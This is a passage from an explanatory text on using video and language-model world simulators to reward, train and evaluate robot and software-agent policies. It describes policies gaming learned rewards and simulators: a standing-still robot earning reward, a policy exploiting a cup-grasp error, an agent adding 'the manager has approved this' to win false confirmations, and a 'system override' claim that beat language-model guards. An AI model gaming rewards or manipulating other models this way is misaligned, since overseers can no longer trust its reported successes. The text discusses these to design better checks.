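A clear, physically plausible video of a robot that fails completely has *T* = 0, *P* = 1 and *V* = 1, so this formula gives it 0.30. A video model could get that reward by showing a robot standing still. The system therefore also sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or the video doesn't show enough to tell whether it succeeded.

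Without the extra rule, the system gave positive rewards to 48 of the 60 test clips that showed failures or hid the outcome. With the rule, it rewarded none of them and still rewarded all 20 clips that showed real progress. With a different language model inside the system, the rule reduced the errors from 51 to 3. Both general-purpose reward models gave positive rewards to all 60 clips, but they gave no clip a zero, so this comparison partly reflects their scoring scales.

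These results are preliminary because an automatic system rather than people produced the correct labels, and the researchers had used the same clips to develop their method. Training with the new reward raised three video models' scores on questions about their videos by 0.8 to 3.1 points, but this doesn't show that the models would be better for training robots.

### Use a video model as a test bed

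A video model can also test a policy trained elsewhere. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how Google DeepMind adapted its Veo 2 video model to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot. The researchers compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For ordinary scenes, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success.

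They also edited the opening image to create unfamiliar scenes, then set up similar scenes in the real world. For one policy, the video model correctly predicted that having to handle an unfamiliar object would lower success most, followed by a new background, and that extra toys on the table would matter least. Across these changes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

The same method revealed unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop as instructed while scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced both failures on a real robot using props. However, the video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and simulated contact with small objects poorly, so a safe-looking video is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

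Researchers usually report how well predicted and real success rates correlate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of video models as test beds, treats this correlation as a key measure. But the correlation can be perfect even when every prediction is wrong. If three policies succeed 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time and the video model predicts 50, 70 and 90 percent, the correlation is 1. Such predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy, but not for deciding whether it is ready to use. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise finds these tests useful for ranking policies even though the predicted rates do not always match the real ones.

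A correlation across several tasks can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real success for two policies on each of three tasks. A video model could achieve a high correlation by predicting which tasks are easy, even if it couldn't predict which policy does better on each one.

It also matters whether the policy reacts to the generated video. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model trained on both failures and successes received the opening image and full action sequence for each attempt, and achieved a correlation of 0.983 for six policies. *OSCAR* (2026) also supplied the actions in advance and found a significant correlation for seven policies. Such tests measure how well the model predicts the outcome of those actions, but not what happens when a false image makes the policy choose a different action, which leads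 to another false image.

When policies did react to the generated video in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made the tasks too easy. The size of the error is uncertain because the comparison used only three policies, with only five real attempts per policy on each task.

Speed settings can also change how a video model ranks policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested several models with two noise-removal passes per prediction. Models trained only to reconstruct images ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. Models trained to make their internal states predictable over time kept the correct order. An engineer should therefore validate a video model at the speed setting that later tests will use.

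### Do not test a policy in the model that trained it

A video model that accurately evaluates a policy can become badly wrong about it after the policy is trained in the model. Suppose the model shows a success whenever the robot pinches a cup by the rim, but the real cup always slips. Before training, the policy succeeds in 40 percent of real trials and pinches the rim in another 2 percent, so the model predicts 42 percent. Training in the model teaches the policy to pinch the rim in 55 percent of trials, and its real success rate falls to 35 percent, so the model now predicts 90 percent. The model gap has grown from 2 to 55 points without any change to the video model.

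The same caution applies to training curves. Liu and colleagues plotted rising success rates for their two real-world tasks, but the video model had produced those rates. The 50.0 and 53.3 percent success rates came from separate trials on the robot.

Testing a policy in a second video model is better than testing it only in the one it was trained in, especially if the second model uses a different network and learned from different recordings. If the policy has improved in the first model but not the second, it has probably exploited the first model's errors. Improvement in both is less informative, because both models may have learned from recordings that contain too few failures. Some trials on the real robot are still necessary, and they should include both the final policy and the one that training started from.

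### Text worlds that a language model makes up

Some agents act by writing text, such as commands to a warehouse's ordering system. A language model can simulate that system by reading each command and writing a plausible reply. The model is then a learned simulator, even if nobody trained it to be one. Unless another program keeps the records, the state of the simulated warehouse exists only in the conversation.

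Suppose the agent orders crate 7 to the dock twice. The real system would report an error the second time, but the language model may fail to account for the first order and confirm another delivery. The agent may also learn that adding "the manager has approved this" makes the language model confirm almost anything. A policy trained on these invented successes can learn to produce more of them.

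Such exploitation happened in Georgiev and colleagues' guard puzzle. The program that finally beat the language models playing the guards won by claiming a system override, which should have had no effect under the puzzle's rules.

### Text worlds that a language model writes as code

A language model can instead write a program that simulates the world. For the guard puzzle, the program would record which guards lie and accept only properly formed questions. The correct strategy would then win every time, and the program would reject a claim about an override as an invalid question.

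The program can still contain mistakes, but they resemble the rule bugs in games. Suppose the code for moving a crate adds it to the dock's list but doesn't remove it from the shelf's list. An agent that earns 20 per delivery and loses 1 per command could order the same crate ten times for a simulated return of 190. In the real warehouse, only the first order would work, so the return would be 10 and the model gap would be 180.

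An engineer can find this bug by reading the code or by testing that the number of crates stays the same after every move. Replaying real commands and comparing the replies would help find other bugs. Once the engineer fixes the faulty line, no agent can exploit it again. If a language model makes up the replies instead, the engineer can add an instruction to prevent one false answer, but a slightly different message may still produce it.

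Code written by the language model may run without errors and still misrepresent how the real ordering system works. If the model also writes the tests, they may contain the same error, so the tests should come from real records or from someone who knows the system. The program may also omit events that nobody thought of, such as a jammed scanner. Like a physics engine, it is an exact simulator only if people will judge the agent by its performance inside the program.

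The two approaches can be combined by having a program track the crates and calculate the reward while a language model writes the customers' emails. A persuasive message might then change what a simulated customer writes, but it couldn't make the program record a delivery that hadn't happened.

The robots learned from video and the guard puzzle had no real counterpart, so neither experiment measures how well training in a text world transfers to a real system. An engineer can measure transfer by testing the agent on the same real tasks before and after training, with safeguards against harmful commands, and comparing the change in performance with the improvement in the simulated world. Someone should also check the records afterwards, because a reply confirming a delivery doesn't prove that the crate has moved.
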